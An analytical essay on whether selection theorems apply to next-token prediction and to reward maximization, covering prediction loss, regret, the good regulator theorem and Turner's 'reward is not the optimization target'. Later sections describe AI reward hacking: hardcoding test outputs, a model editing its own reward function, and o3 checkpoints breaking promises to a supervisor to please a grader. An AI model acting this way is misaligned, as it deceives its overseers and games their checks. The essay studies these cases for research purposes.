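# Which premises of selection theorems hold for next-token prediction and which for reward maximization

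## The two training objectives and the idea of a selection theorem

A selection theorem is a mathematical result of the form "any system that performs this well under these conditions has, or behaves as if it has, this structure". The structure may be a model of the surrounding world, a consistent set of preferences, or a tendency to gain power. AI safety researchers use such results to reason about systems whose inner workings they cannot yet read well. For example, if training makes a system good at its task, and every system that good at the task has a world model, then researchers can conclude, without examining its internals, that the trained system has one.

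Whether that argument holds depends on whether the training meets the premises, or conditions, that the theorem assumes. Large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) go through two kinds of training, which meet different premises. In next-token prediction, a model predicts the next piece of an existing text. In reward maximization, it takes actions, and a grader scores the results.

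### Prediction loss

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Given $x_{<t}$, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Prediction loss is the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

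$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Other names for it are log loss and cross-entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

Suppose the whole text is "good morning", two tokens long. The model gives "good" a probability of 1/2, and gives "morning" a probability of 1/4 after "good". The losses on the two tokens are 1 bit and 2 bits, which add up to 3 bits, or 1.5 bits per token. The model's probability for the whole text is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the negative base-2 log of 1/8 is also 3 bits. The two totals always match because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. A model that gets every next-token probability right therefore also gets the probability of every whole text right, as *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains.

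With this loss, a forecaster cannot improve its expected score by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Let $q$ be the true distribution, $p$ the forecast, and $S(p,q)$ the expected score, where higher is better. The rule is proper if $S(p,q) \le S(q,q)$ for every $p$, and strictly proper if equality holds only when $p = q$. The log score is strictly proper, and prediction loss is the log score with its sign flipped.

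Take a coin that lands heads with chance 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 pays, on average,

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.881 \text{ bits per toss.}$$

A forecast of 0.5 for heads has an expected loss of 1 bit. The expected loss is 1.103 bits for a forecast of 0.9 and 2.003 bits for 0.99, and it is infinite for a forecast of 1 because the coin sometimes lands tails. Some scoring rules do not make the true probability the best forecast. If the forecaster's score were the probability given to the actual outcome, a forecast of $p$ for heads would score $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$ on average, and the best forecast would be $p = 1$, even though heads is not certain.

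The 0.881 bits that remain under a perfect forecast are the entropy of the coin, written $H(q)$, the part of the outcome that no forecaster can remove. In general the expected loss splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log p] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecast is from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they match. So the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the data, which is zero only if the data contain no randomness.

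Many other scoring rules are strictly proper. Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarization models on two of them, the Brier score and the spherical score, instead of the log score, and found that this could substantially improve the generated text. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) also uses a strictly proper rule, for a model with continuous outputs whose likelihood is intractable. The log score dominates language modelling because it is the only proper rule (up to constants) that depends only on the probability of what actually occurred. Using any other proper rule to score a forecast over all possible texts would require summing over an enormous number of texts.

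Nobody knows the floor for real text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss (which it calls log-perplexity) of successive models on a collection of the company's own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki does not expect any model to reach 0, but he does not know the entropy of the data, so it is unclear how far below 0.76 a better model could go.

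### Outcome reward

Reward for outcomes needs a vocabulary for acting, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function

$$P_{ss'}(a) = P(S_{t+1}=s' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a),$$

the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking an action in a state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how things got there. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the same object with the reward left out, since the goals in their theorem come from elsewhere.

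A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps what a system has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps that count. Training on outcome reward tries to make the expected total reward, or expected return, as high as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

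Many versions also discount later rewards, so that a point now is worth more than a point later.

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 for fixing a bug. It can patch the code immediately, which works with probability 0.4 and ends the episode either way. Or it can run the tests first, which gives no reward but reveals where the bug is, so a patch then works with probability 0.9. With a horizon of one step, patching immediately is the best policy, with an expected reward of 0.4 compared with 0 for running the tests. With a horizon of two steps, running the tests and then patching is best, with an expected reward of 0.9 compared with 0.4 for patching immediately. The longer horizon makes it optimal to give up an immediate chance of reward to reach a better state.

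Real agents rarely see the full state. A coding agent, for example, sees the output of its commands and has to infer the rest. A partially observed Markov decision process models this situation. A hidden state produces each observation with some probability, and the policy can use only the history of observations and actions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves theorems for both the fully observed and partially observed cases, and the partially observed case is harder.

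Developers train current language models on both objectives, one after the other. They first pretrain a model to minimize prediction loss on a very large body of text. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), reports his comparison of loss with an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904,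 and o3 has 0.902, but their capability scores are 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. So a premise about success at tasks can hold for one model and fail for another with the same prediction loss.

### Fixed text and changing states

For selection theorems, the most important difference between the objectives is what a model's output can affect. In pretraining the text already exists. If a model gives "morning" a probability of 1/4 after "good", or 0.9, or nearly nothing, the next training position still has "good morning" as its context. The expected loss, in the form that Shao and colleagues give it, makes this visible:

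$$-\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim q}\left[S\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

In next-token prediction, the contexts $x_{<t}$ come from the data distribution $q$, and the model's forecast $p$ appears only in the score. Expected return is instead an average over trajectories that the policy helps to determine. For example, a coding agent that writes a patch immediately never reaches the state in which it knows where the bug is.

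One can force prediction into the other mould. Let the state be the text so far, the action be the forecast, and the reward be the log of the probability given to the token that came next. That is a legitimate Markov decision process, but a degenerate one, because every action leads to the same next state with the same probability. No forecast can set up a better position later, so the best policy is to maximize each step's reward separately, and the coding agent's sacrifice of 0.4 now for 0.9 later has no counterpart. (One set of weights does serve every position, so a model of limited size still has to trade accuracy in one place against accuracy in another. That trade never alters the text.)

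Nayebi explicitly assumes that actions influence transitions, meaning that in at least one state, two different actions give some next state different probabilities. The degenerate process above violates this assumption. For the hidden-state theorems, Nayebi splits the agent's output into an action, which can change the environment, and a one-bit report, which by construction cannot. A pretraining forecast resembles the report in that it does not change the environment.

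When someone uses a language model to write, each token the model produces is added to the context for the next one. The model's outputs therefore affect what comes later, but pretraining does not score this generated text.

### Wentworth's programme

The name "selection theorem" comes from John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong that proposed the search for such results as a research programme. Wentworth uses "type signature" to mean a description of an agent's parts, what passes between them and the environment, and how this abstract description relates to the underlying physical or computational system. A selection theorem is a result about which type signatures a process such as natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour in a broad class of environments. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) illustrates why the environment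 matters with an agent that represents the world as an array of pixels. This representation works well in Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything a player needs, but it can make an agent fail badly in other environments.

A selection theorem can state a property of all or most of the best policies without mentioning selection. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on Wentworth's post that such a theorem describes agents that perform well in a certain sense, so applying it requires the further assumption that the process in question produces such agents. This assumption is often reasonable, but it is a claim about training that a proof about optimal policies does not establish.

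The usual measure of performance is regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. Nayebi uses a normalized form, $\delta = 1 - V/V^*$, where $V$ is the policy's chance of success and $V^*$ is the highest chance any policy could have. Suppose that four times out of five the coding agent runs the tests first, and otherwise it patches immediately. It succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The best possible probability is 0.90, so its regret is about 0.11. Richens and colleagues require a bound of this kind on every goal up to a given complexity, while Nayebi requires it only on average over a set of tasks, which is much easier to satisfy.

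For prediction, the analogue of regret is the excess of the loss over the entropy. For the coin, a forecast of 0.5 has an excess of 0.119 bits. The entropy of real text is unknown, so a low loss does not by itself establish low regret. A success rate does bound regret, because no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time therefore has a regret of at most 5%, even if the best policy is unknown.

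On the structure side, "world model" is the term that most needs defining. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that people use it for dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and even policies. Richens and colleagues use a narrow, testable definition, in which a world model is an approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the environment's transition function whose error is at most some $\epsilon$. Suppose a patch will work 90% of the time once the agent has found the bug. A system that implies 85% has an error of 0.05 on that transition. Because the definition includes the action, representing the state is not enough. If researchers can read off from a network whether the agent has found the bug, the network represents the state, but it has a world model only if they can also extract what each action would lead to.

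A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that a system's choices maximize the expected value of those numbers. It differs from reward, which developers choose and use in training to adjust the system. A utility function describes the trained system's choices, which may maximize the reward, maximize something else, or fit no utility function.

A utility function may fit a system's behaviour without existing anywhere inside the system. In the two-step example, a lookup table with the entries "bug not found: run the tests" and "bug found: patch" makes the same choices as an agent that values a fixed bug at 1 and an unfixed one at 0 and maximizes the expectation, yet the table stores no values and computes no expectations. A conclusion is "as-if" when it establishes that a structure describes the system's behaviour but leaves open whether anything inside the system corresponds to that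 structure. The classical theorems about rational preference support only as-if conclusions. In Wentworth's terms, their utility functions relate to the system only through "behavioral equivalence".

Most of the claims about trained models are based on six families of results. The oldest dates from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from axioms about preference.

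| Result | What counts as performing well | Structure that people infer |
|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | Holding an outcome steady with the simplest possible regulator | A model of the system under regulation |
| Internal model principle | Cancelling a persistent disturbance, even when details of the controlled system vary | A copy, inside the controller, of the process that generates the disturbance |
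| Results on optimal prediction | Reaching the lowest possible prediction loss | A belief state: a summary of past observations that predicts the whole future as well as the full past would |
| Theorems on success at many goals | Low regret on a wide range of multi-step goals | A world model |
| Coherence theorems | Never choosing a strategy that some alternative beats for certain | Probabilities and a utility function, in the as-if sense |
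| Power-seeking theorems | Acting optimally, for most of the reward functions one could pick | An instrumental drive: a tendency to seek things such as resources or continued operation because they help with many different goals |

Only the row on optimal prediction uses prediction loss to measure performance. The other rows concern systems that regulate, choose or act. In a review of Wentworth's post, DragonGod objected to the whole programme on these grounds, arguing that base large language models, which have only been pretrained, are powerful but do not look much like agents, so theorems exclusively about agents could miss them. Wentworth advised improving the theorems by trying to apply an existing one to a real system and seeing what goes wrong.

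## How to check whether a theorem applies to a training objective

A selection theorem usually describes an abstract agent that takes actions in an environment. Applying it to a language model requires deciding which parts of training correspond to which parts of the theorem, and mistakes in this step are easy to miss. Asking five questions will catch the common ones. It helps to ask them in order, because a bad answer to an early question is often enough to show that the theorem does not apply.

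### 1. What in training plays the agent, the action and the outcome?

Wentworth (2021), in *Some existing selection theorems*, points out that theorems about coherent preferences assume an agent that faces "bets". In a financial market, the bets are obvious. In other settings, someone has to define them so that they work the way the proof requires.

Pretraining leaves a similar choice open. We can reasonably treat the action as a single token or as the whole probability distribution that the model outputs, but the optimal policy depends on which we choose. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, if the action is to name one side and the reward is 1 for being right, the best policy names heads every time. The best policy instead reports a 0.7 probability of heads if the action is a distribution and the reward is the log score.

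An argument goes wrong if it switches partway through between treating the predicted distribution as the model's action and treating the token as its action. For example, someone might use a model's low loss to show that it is close to optimal, and then conclude that it picks tokens in order to bring something about. This doesn't follow, because low loss shows that the model's distributions are close to optimal, and the conclusion requires that its choice of tokens is.

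What a theorem guarantees also depends on how the environment is defined. Suppose a model learns through reinforcement learning to solve maths problems by writing out its reasoning. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the transition function just appends the token to the text. A theorem that guarantees an accurate model of this function guarantees very little, and nothing about whatever the maths problem describes. If the model can also run commands, their output becomes part of the text, and predicting that output takes real knowledge.

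### 2. Does the action affect anything besides its own score?

Many proofs compare the states that different actions lead to, so they need an environment in which different actions lead to different states. The test is to change one output, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the system's later inputs change. A thermostat's output changes its later temperature readings, but a weather forecast doesn't change the weather, even if both systems rely on the same physics. Next-token predictions in pretraining are like weather forecasts in that they don't change the model's later inputs.

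Pretraining does not score generated text, so a low pretraining loss is no evidence of skill at steering conversations. It is therefore a mistake to cite a deployed chatbot's influence on conversations to justify applying a theorem to pretraining.

### 3. Does the theorem cover one task, many tasks or most reward functions?

Suppose a coding agent always succeeds on 95 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other five, which a better agent could do. Its average regret is 5%, but its regret on each of the five failed tasks is 100%. The agent meets the premise of a theorem that requires low average regret, but not the premise of one that requires low regret on every task. A high benchmark average therefore doesn't show that the stronger premise holds.

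Conclusions in the same paper can require different ranges of tasks. In Nayebi's work, low average regret is enough to force world models and belief-like memory, but the result on variables that persistently track which regime the agent is in also requires a mixture of tasks.

Power-seeking theorems are about most reward functions. If 90% of all possible reward functions favour some action, the developers' reward function still may not favour it. We also cannot infer a 90% probability that it does, because developers do not choose reward functions at random.

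### 4. Where do the side conditions come from?

A side condition may come from the objective or the architecture, or it may not hold at all. For example, the Gooder Regulator Theorem, Wentworth's improved version of the good regulator theorem, assumes pressure towards good outcomes and towards a model that takes up little space. Prediction loss contains no term for space. Limited network size or a penalty on large weights may create some of the pressure to save space, but then the conclusion depends on these choices and could fail for a bigger network with the same loss.

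Some side conditions are hard to spot because the theorem's usual statement leaves them out. Wentworth gives the example of the coherence theorems, which rely on an unstated assumption that the system has no internal state. Markets have internal state that nobody can bet on, so a market need not behave like a single agent maximizing expected utility, even though markets are the standard example of a system that no trader can exploit. Economists have long known that markets can differ from a single agent in this way. When internal state is allowed, the natural description is a committee of agents with different utility functions, though Wentworth proved this only for the case without probabilities.

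### 5. Is the conclusion about behaviour, about what one can compute from behaviour, or about internals?

An as-if conclusion gives a description that fits the behaviour, which can be a very weak claim because any behaviour fits some utility function. A stronger conclusion is that an observer could compute something from the system's choices. Suppose the coding agent has found the bug, and an experimenter repeatedly offers it a choice between patching and a lottery that pays the same reward as a successful patch with a known probability. If the agent patches whenever the lottery's chance is below 85% and takes the lottery whenever it is above 85%, its choices imply an 85% chance of a successful patch. The experimenter can infer this even if the number 0.85 appears nowhere in the network.

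A conclusion about internals is a claim that some part of the system carries the information. Anyone who hopes to find a world model with interpretability tools, or to edit one, needs this kind of conclusion. But a theorem that provides it may have assumed part of what it seems to show. *Selection Theorems* warns that such results typically assume some features of an agent, often implicitly, and derive the others. For instance, the Gooder Regulator Theorem starts from a diagram that already divides the regulator into parts, then shows that one of them qualifies as a "model".

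### Prediction loss as a one-step reward

A theorem about reward maximizers may apply to pretraining even though pretraining has no explicit reward, because minimizing prediction loss can be described as maximizing reward. If the forecast is the action, the log probability of the true token is the reward, and each episode lasts one step, then the average reward is exactly minus the prediction loss. The policy that minimizes the loss therefore also maximizes the reward.

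One can also keep single tokens as the actions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that the usual training update for prediction is a policy-gradient update, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, for a one-step episode. Given the text so far, $s$, the model samples a token $a$ from its own distribution $\pi$. If $x$ is the token that actually came next, the model receives

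$$r(s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

which is one over the token's probability if it matches the true token, and zero otherwise. The update treats this reward as a constant. Suppose the model gives "morning" a probability of 1/4 and "morning" is correct. It samples "morning" a quarter of the time and gets a reward of 4 when it does. Since 1/4 × 4 = 1, the average update is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla \log \pi(x \mid s),$$

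the same as for prediction loss. Wrong tokens receive no penalty, but they lose probability anyway because the probabilities have to sum to 1.

It is hard to apply selection theorems to this second version because the reward depends on the policy. If the probability of "morning" rises to 1/2, the reward for sampling it falls to 2, and the expected reward is 1 before and after. No fixed reward function gives a better predictor a higher score, so a theorem about optimal policies for a fixed reward does not apply. The version with distributions as actions does not have this problem.

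The alignment writer porby reaches a similar view in *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*. With a suitable reward, reinforcement learning could produce an equivalent predictor in the limit, although much less efficiently. In porby's view, a typical predictor differs from a typical game-playing agent in how much room it has for intermediate steps. An agent that must make thousands of moves before it gets any reward has to learn a policy made almost entirely of moves that have no value in themselves. A predictor gets its score immediately, so such moves would serve no purpose.

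The number of steps before the score matters to whether a theorem applies, but the scoring formula does not. *RLP* (2025) brings reinforcement learning into pretraining and still scores predictions, but the model writes a chain of thought before it predicts the next token. The reward is the log probability of the true token after the thought, minus the log probability that a baseline model gives it without one. If the baseline gives "morning" a probability of 1/4 and the thought raises it to 1/2, the reward is 1 bit. The original text stays fixed, but the thought changes what the model reads before it predicts, and is useful only for that prediction. porby imagines a more extreme case, in which a model has to explore a physical environment, collect clues and trick gatekeepers before it gives its forecast. Conversely, reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions with one-token answers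 has the same short horizon as pretraining.

| Training set-up | What earns the score | Steps before the score | What an output can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Log probability of the true token | One | Nothing |
| One-token answers to multiple-choice questions | A correct answer | One | Nothing |
| *RLP* | Gain in log probability from a thought | Many | The model's own context |
| Coding agent | A fixed bug | Many | The code, and what the agent finds out about it |

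Theorems about many goals require an agent to face different goals in the same situation, because comparing its choices across goals reveals what it expects its actions to do. Next-token prediction does not meet this premise, since a pretraining corpus contains many contexts, such as recipes, chess games and court judgments, but the goal in each is to match the next token. In its one-step form, prediction also involves no future to plan for, and the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues does not cover myopic agents, which care only about the next step.

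### From the optimum to the trained network

Even when a theorem passes all five checks, Rohin Shah's caveat applies: someone has to show separately that training produces systems that perform well. The theorem also doesn't determine which of the many such systems gradient descent will find. In a review of *Selection Theorems*, DragonGod considers it a great strength that these results abstract away the optimization process, so that only the performance measure matters and the conclusions still hold when the architecture changes. The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes the best-known case against relying on this abstraction in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

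Turner starts from the role of reward in policy-gradient training, where it is a number that determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces what the network just did. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations led the robot to do this, such as recognizing and grasping trash. If the robot later works out that the button drives its training, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never reinforced a decision made for the sake of the button. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and argues that training does not produce such agents by default.

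Turner argues that if training selects for agents that get high reward, it selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching goals and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly care about other things.

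Theorems guarantee that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge to an optimal policy, but only under demanding conditions, including that the agent explores enough. For example, a coding agent might patch immediately in 999 of every 1,000 episodes, for an average reward of 0.4, and run the tests first in the other one, for a reward of 0.9. Over 500 training episodes, there is about a 61% chance that it never runs the tests first, so no update contains evidence that a better policy exists.

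The main reply to Turner is that lower loss, or higher reward, is still a strong reason to expect gradient descent to favour one model over another. Local search has biases, but nobody has shown that they work against reward-seeking in particular. Suppose the coding agent can fix the bug 90% of the time, and in half of the remaining cases it could pass by hardcoding the outputs that the tests check for. An agent that only tries to fix bugs gets an average reward of 0.90, and one that tries to pass the tests by any means gets 0.95. Training favours the second if exploration finds the trick. If nothing can fool the tests, both get 0.90 and Turner's point holds, since reward does not distinguish them. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how often the grader scores the task incorrectly during training, which happens fairly often in practice.

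People also disagree about which algorithms the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods.

In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws his earlier argument that a network could not come to seek reward early in training because it would not yet have the concept. Language models learn about reward in pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He argues that models that hardcode test outputs are exploiting a badly specified task, not pursuing the reward signal for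 its own sake. Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials in an Anthropic experiment that nudged it towards doing so. Some commenters doubted that the distinction between exploiting a task and pursuing reward matters much. One suggested that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and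 in the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotes. On average across 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. The rise was weaker and less certain on some evaluations.

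This is hard to reconcile with the view that reward shapes a network but leaves it indifferent to what earns reward. It also means that rewarding honesty in training is weak evidence that the model will be honest when it believes nobody is grading. But it does not show that o3 became a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise both completes the task and pleases the grader, and the researchers' definition includes models that please the grader for the sake of some other goal.

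Prediction loss has the same gap, and Turner says this about loss signals in general. If a corpus consists of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a lookup table can predict every answer perfectly, and so can a network that has learned to add. Both have the lowest possible loss, but the table has no entry for 100 + 100, which the network can answer. Expected loss weights each context by how often it occurs in the data, so even a strictly proper score doesn't constrain the forecast in a context that never occurs. Rare contexts have little weight. Doing 10 bits worse than possible on one token in a million adds only 0.00001 bits to a model's average loss.

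This happens in real supervised learning. Højmark and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. In language modelling, Wu and colleagues trained models with several variants of their one-step reward. The models reached similar perplexity, a standard measure of prediction loss, but their performance differed significantly after further training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics. Models that had concentrated more probability on the true token did better.

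The gap is narrower for prediction in one respect, because a predictor does not have to explore. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001, its loss is about 10 bits and the update directly raises that token's probability. A reinforcement learning agent that tries the right action once in 1,000 episodes learns nothing about that action in most of them. porby argues in *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* that trillions of such immediate corrections leave far fewer possible models than an occasional reward at the end of a long task. This seems right for text like the training data. As porby acknowledges, the corrections constrain behaviour on other inputs much less, and they do not guarantee that gradient descent finds a model whose aims match the objective.

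If a theorem requires only low regret, and evaluators can measure how often the finished model succeeds on the tasks the theorem covers, they do not need to argue about what gradient descent tends to find. This does not work for a theorem that requires an exactly optimal policy, because a measured success rate below 100% does not show that a policy is optimal unless the best possible rate is known.

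## The good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem applies only to exactly optimal systems, so a high success rate is not enough. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, proves a much weaker result than its title states. That result does not establish their conclusion that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment, a conclusion that would presumably extend to trained networks.

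### The theorem and its proof

Let $S$ be the state of a system, such as the weather outside a building, and let $R$ be the action of a regulator, such as a heating controller. ($R$ does not denote reward here.) Together, $S$ and $R$ determine an outcome $Z = \psi(R,S)$, such as the temperature indoors. The regulator sees $S$ and chooses action $R$ with probability $P(R \mid S)$.

Conant and Ashby considered several measures of success, including whether the outcome falls in a set of good outcomes. They chose the entropy of the outcome, $H(Z)$, which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower $H(Z)$. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the state, $R = h(S)$. "Simplest" means only that the regulator contains no needless randomness.

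The proof uses the concavity of entropy. Take two outcomes with probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2$, and move an amount $\Delta$ of probability from the less likely one to the more likely one. Entropy then changes at the rate

$$\log\frac{p_2-\Delta}{p_1+\Delta},$$

which is negative for every $\Delta > 0$, so the move always lowers entropy. Now imagine an optimal regulator that, in some state, sometimes takes an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. It could achieve a lower entropy by always taking the action whose outcome is more probable overall, which contradicts its being optimal. So in any given state, all the actions it takes lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random achieves nothing, and the simplest regulator always takes the same one.

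Here is a controller's situation as a table, with the three kinds of weather equally likely:

| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Cold | Cold |
| Mild | Hot | Comfortable | Cold |
| Hot | Hot | Hot | Comfortable |

Suppose a controller heats a room in cold weather, stays off in mild weather, and either stays off or cools in hot weather, with equal probability. The room is comfortable with probability 5/6 and hot with probability 1/6, an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the controller always cools in hot weather instead, the entropy falls to zero. The controller's action is then a function of the weather, as the theorem requires. Each kind of weather also gets a different action, so the weather can be inferred from the action alone.

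Now install a heater so powerful that the room ends up hot in any weather:

| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Hot | Cold | Cold |
| Mild | Hot | Comfortable | Cold |
| Hot | Hot | Hot | Comfortable |

A controller that always heats has zero outcome entropy and uses no randomness, so it is a good regulator by both of Conant and Ashby's criteria. Its action is a constant function of the weather, so it carries no information about the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that it makes little sense to call the regulator a model in such cases. A controller that heats in cold and mild weather and switches off in hot weather is just as good. The theorem therefore does not determine whether a good regulator's action varies with the state.

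Even when the action does vary, calling the regulator a "model" is generous. Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that just copies its input to its output would count as a model of a very complex system. He describes the original paper's title and summary as perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics.

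The theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the state directly, so it is an awkward fit for an ordinary thermostat, which measures the room's temperature and not the weather. Conant and Ashby discussed such regulators, which respond to errors instead of their causes. They considered them inferior because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond, so some variation always remains. A cow, by contrast, senses a cold wind through its skin and starts producing heat before its blood has cooled.

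### Checking the original theorem

The obvious way to apply the theorem to prediction loss is to treat the next token as the state and the forecast as the action. The first premise then fails, because the predictor's input includes only the text before that token.

It is also unclear what should count as the outcome in next-token prediction. If the outcome is the token, forecasts can't change its entropy, so every predictor is optimal under Conant and Ashby's criterion of minimum entropy. If the outcome is the loss, the criterion can favour a wrong forecast. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of exactly 1 bit on every toss, so the entropy of the loss is zero. The true forecast, 0.7, has a loss of 0.515 bits on heads and 1.737 bits on tails. Its average loss is lower, but the entropy of its loss is 0.881 bits, so the criterion would select the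 forecast of 0.5.

The theorem's conclusion is no more useful here. If the actions are tokens, a model that samples from the best forecast for the coin outputs heads 70% of the time and tails 30% of the time, so its action is not a function of its input. If the actions are forecasts, they are a function of the text, but that is also true of a network with random weights, so it cannot be evidence of what low loss requires.

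Outcome reward comes closer to the theorem's setting, since the agent's actions do affect the outcome. But a policy can have low outcome entropy and still earn low reward. Suppose the reward with the powerful heater is 1 for a comfortable room and 0 otherwise. The best policy stays off in mild weather and cools in hot weather, for an average reward of 2/3 and an outcome entropy of at least 0.918 bits. The controller that always heats has an entropy of zero and a reward of zero. *A Straightforward Explanation* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F. Minimizing entropy and maximizing reward agree when perfect success is possible and counts as a single outcome, as with the first heater, but most tasks don't meet both conditions.

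Agents trained on outcome reward also rarely see the full state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the proof to a regulator that sees only an observation $X$ related to $S$, and to outcomes that are partly random. The regulator's action is then a function of the posterior $P(S \mid X)$, the probability of each state given the observation. The result still describes only behaviour and leaves open whether the regulator computes the posterior internally.

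Even the ban on randomness can fail, because the usual penalty for drifting from the pretrained model tends to make the best policy random. For instance, if the pretrained model picks each of two actions half the time, the actions earn rewards of 1 and 0, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats with a weight of 1, then the best policy picks the better action only 73% of the time.

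*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly concludes that the theorem does not seem immediately useful for neural networks in general, partly because its premises are so unlikely to hold in practice. That seems right for both next-token prediction and reward maximization.

### Wentworth's repaired theorem

Wentworth first replaces low entropy with high expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator's action is again a function of the posterior. Prediction does meet the premises of this version, at least for a perfect predictor, with the forecast as the action and the log score as the utility. But the result is then only that the best forecast of the next token is the posterior, which we already knew because the log score is strictly proper.

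His second change is the important one. The regulator now receives some information early, has to store what it will need, and receives more information before it acts. He proves that the stored part, $M$, must be equivalent to the posterior under four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to keep the early part until it decides.
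3. Memory is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can while still deciding optimally.
4. The later information can select many different decision problems. Specifically, whenever two early observations give different posteriors, some later information makes the best decision differ between them.

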